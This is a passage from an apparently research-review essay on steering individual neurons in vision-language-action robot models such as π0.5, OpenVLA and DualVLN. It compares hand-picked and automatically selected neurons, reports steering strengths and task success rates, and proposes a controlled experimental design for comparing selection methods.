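The scores under steering varied widely and overlapped with those for six random neurons. Changing the instruction to "Approach the red chips" or "Approach the yellow chips" had a clearer effect. With ten runs per condition, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The result therefore rules out strong, reliable control, but not a modest bias towards the intended colour.

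### Why the two robot results might differ

The two studies disagree about prompts as well as neurons. Prompts worked better for the team with the chips, and training probably explains much of the difference. That team had fine-tuned π0.5 on the same two colour instructions it used as prompts, whereas Häon and colleagues used instructions such as "slow safe place seal on blue plate", which are ungrammatical and were not in the fine-tuning data.

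The concepts also differ in what the model must do to use them. "Low" and "slow" describe the movement itself, so a general push towards lower or slower actions is enough. "Red" is useful only if the model connects it to a place in the camera image, so a neuron that promotes the word "red" may not help the model find red packets, even if its top tokens fit the concept perfectly.

There is some evidence that π0.5 doesn't use words in the way this kind of steering assumes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that when the model was told not to do a task, it still did it in 96.7% of 30 runs. It may treat an instruction as a cue for a familiar movement instead of combining the meanings of the words. But the paper also found that language matters most when the scene allows several goals. Without an instruction, success was 31.6% on tasks where the objects made the goal fairly clear and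 5.8% on tasks where they didn't. A table with both red and yellow packets is ambiguous, so it should have been a good place to test words for colours.

The models' architecture may matter even more. π0-FAST produces movements as tokens, using the same transformer that contains the steered neurons. In π0.5, a separate network called the action expert produces the movements, using information from the main transformer. The neurons for "red" and "yellow" were in the main transformer, so they could affect the arm only through the action expert.

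*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* shows in simulations that the effect of switching off SAE features can depend heavily on where they are in the model. Switching off one selected feature in the main transformer left the success rate between 94% and 97%, close to the normal 97%. Doing the same in the action expert usually reduced it to nearly zero. Switching off 16 random features in the main transformer's first layer cut success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8%, but doing so in the second-to-last layer had almost no effect.

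This is a particular problem for methods based on top tokens, because they tend to find their best matches in later layers. In π0.5, the action expert doesn't use the output of the main transformer's last layer, so steering a neuron there can't affect the arm's movement. The paper doesn't list the layers of the colour neurons, but if most were in late layers, we should expect weak results.

However, architecture can't be the whole explanation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* also reports that editing the language side made four of five robot models choose the right goal without an instruction, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. So editing the language side can make a model choose a goal, but changing six neurons with the right top tokens may not be the right edit.

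### How much depends on strength

Babu and colleagues varied the strength of steering more systematically. Their two controllers adjust the activations of ten neurons, chosen by automatic search and a human check, to make OpenVLA lift its arm higher or move it faster while still completing its tasks. They compared these controllers with fixed activations.

One controller uses PID, a standard engineering method that responds to the current error, the total of past errors, and how quickly the error is changing. The other is a small network that learned by trial and error and was rewarded for both showing the intended behaviour and completing the task. The table gives average success rates over four groups of ten simulated tasks.

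| Steering | Success when steering height | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.37% | 71.37% |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.75% | 71.63% |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.25% | 57.88% |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.37% | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 71.00% | 72.50% |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 76.12% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 20 took height steering from harmless to very damaging. Two selection methods compared only at strength 20 would probably both look useless, and at 5 they might look equally harmless.

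The fixed-strength results also suggest that selection matters, though it isn't clear how. Holding the same ten neurons at 20 is the same intervention whether the goal is height or speed, so it should give the same success rate. The rates were 27.37% and 1.8%, which suggests that the fixed runs used different neurons for the two goals. Babu and colleagues don't say which ones. If they weren't the ten neurons that the controllers used, then the fixed and adjustable runs differed in their choice of neurons as well as in strength.

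The learned controller's higher success rates are not evidence that it steered well, because it may have kept success high mainly by steering very little. Under this controller, the arm's average height differed from the unsteered robot's by −2.8, +0.6, −0.1 and +0.4 cm in the four groups of tasks, although the target was double the starting height. Average speed changed by less than 0.3 cm per second in every group, although the target was 30 cm per second, about twice the normal average.

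The controller could also have improved success without any help from the neurons' meanings. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for completing that task. A controller trained on ten random neurons might have found useful adjustments too, but the paper reports no such test. Some of the gain may also be due to chance. With 800 runs per condition, the 2.5-point improvement for height is about one standard error, and the 4.75-point improvement for speed is about two.

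The controllers did better on another set of simulated tasks, from BridgeData V2. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.93 to 21.38 cm per second, and success rose from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed activation of 20 raised speed further, to 25.18 cm per second, but success fell to 14.9%. These results are the paper's best evidence that adjusting activation strength can change behaviour without ruining task performance, though they don't show that these ten neurons were better than any others.

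The height results on BridgeData V2 also look good, but they rely on "area above threshold", which adds up how far the arm is above a set height over the whole run. A robot that takes longer can get a higher score without lifting its arm higher. On another model, X-VLA, strong fixed steering almost quadrupled this measure while average height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 m.

### Steering a navigation model

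In September 2026, Makowski and colleagues tested their automatically selected neurons in the navigation model DualVLN. They held the neurons for one concept at 10 and those for its opposite at −10, then measured how often the model chose each movement.

| Steering | Forward | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "forward", away from "turn" | +3.2% | −0.8% | −19.3% |
| Towards "left", away from "right" | +0.8% | −3.0% | +7.8% |

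The targeted behaviours all changed in the intended direction, which is encouraging because DualVLN doesn't use these words in its output. However, steering away from "turn" greatly reduced left turns but barely affected right turns. One possible reason is that "right" also means "correct", so some neurons that promote it may have nothing to do with direction.

The test covered only five episodes, so one unusual route could account for much of the 19.3% drop in left turns. It also did not compare the chosen neurons with random ones, and strong steering can change a robot's movements whatever the neurons represent.

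Makowski and colleagues did use a random control for a different method in the same paper. They averaged a navigation model's internal states separately for when it reasoned in words and when it acted directly, then added the difference to the model's internal states to make it reason more often. Reasoning rose from 3% of decisions to between 20% and 100%, depending on how strongly they applied the difference, while adding random vectors left it at 3% or less. A similar control would have made the neuron results much easier to interpret.

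### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments compares manual and automated selection on the same concept in the same model. To do that, researchers could choose one behaviour, such as moving slowly, and one model, such as OpenVLA in simulation. Several people would each pick ten neurons by reading top tokens, and an automatic search would produce several sets of ten using different seed words or settings. Researchers would have to fix all the sets before steering began, so that no one could keep adjusting a set until it worked.

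Comparing the methods requires several sets from each, because a difference between two single sets could be due to luck. If the methods were equally good, the chance that all five hand-picked sets would beat all five automatic ones would be 1 in 252. The researchers should also report how many neurons the sets share. If two sets have eight of their ten neurons in common, we would learn little about the other two from similar results.

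There should also be several random sets, drawn from the same layers as the chosen neurons, because a single random set can be misleading. In a simulation in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, amplifying one randomly chosen SAE feature made a robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and the robot still completed all 30 runs. On another task, a feature chosen by a ranking method raised the lift by 7.2 cm. If that random feature had been the only baseline, the ranking method would have looked barely better than random selection, though a different random feature might have made it look excellent.

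The total change to the residual stream should have the same length for every set of neurons, so matching the activations alone is not enough. Testing each set at three or more strengths would show how much of the intended effect it produces before the robot starts to fail. The sets could then be compared at the same success rate, or at the same perplexity in a language model.

A prompt baseline should use natural wording, such as "slowly put the bowl on the plate". The researchers should say whether the training data included similar instructions, since this probably explains much of the disagreement about prompts. They should also let the steered model control the robot and record whether the robot finishes the task. Otherwise, a set of neurons that makes the robot slow and careful could get the same score as one that slows it so much that it gets stuck.

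One possible design:

| Condition | Sets of ten neurons | Strengths | Runs for each set and strength | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 5 | 3 | 64 | 960 |
| Automatic | 5 | 3 | 64 | 960 |
| Random, from the same layers | 5 | 3 | 64 | 960 |
| Changed prompt | None | None | 64 | 64 |
| No steering | None | None | 64 | 64 |

With 64 runs per set, a comparison between two sets has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The design requires 3,008 runs. Babu and colleagues report that steered OpenVLA takes about 0.2 seconds per step, and their runs last up to 920 steps, or about three minutes. The test would take roughly 150 hours of model time on one graphics card, not counting the simulator.

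A smaller version could repeat the GPT-2 toxicity experiment with ten neurons from a nearest-neighbour search for "safe", "peace" and "thank", taken from the same layers as the hand-picked ones. The person and the algorithm would then have the same target, and GPT-2 is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.
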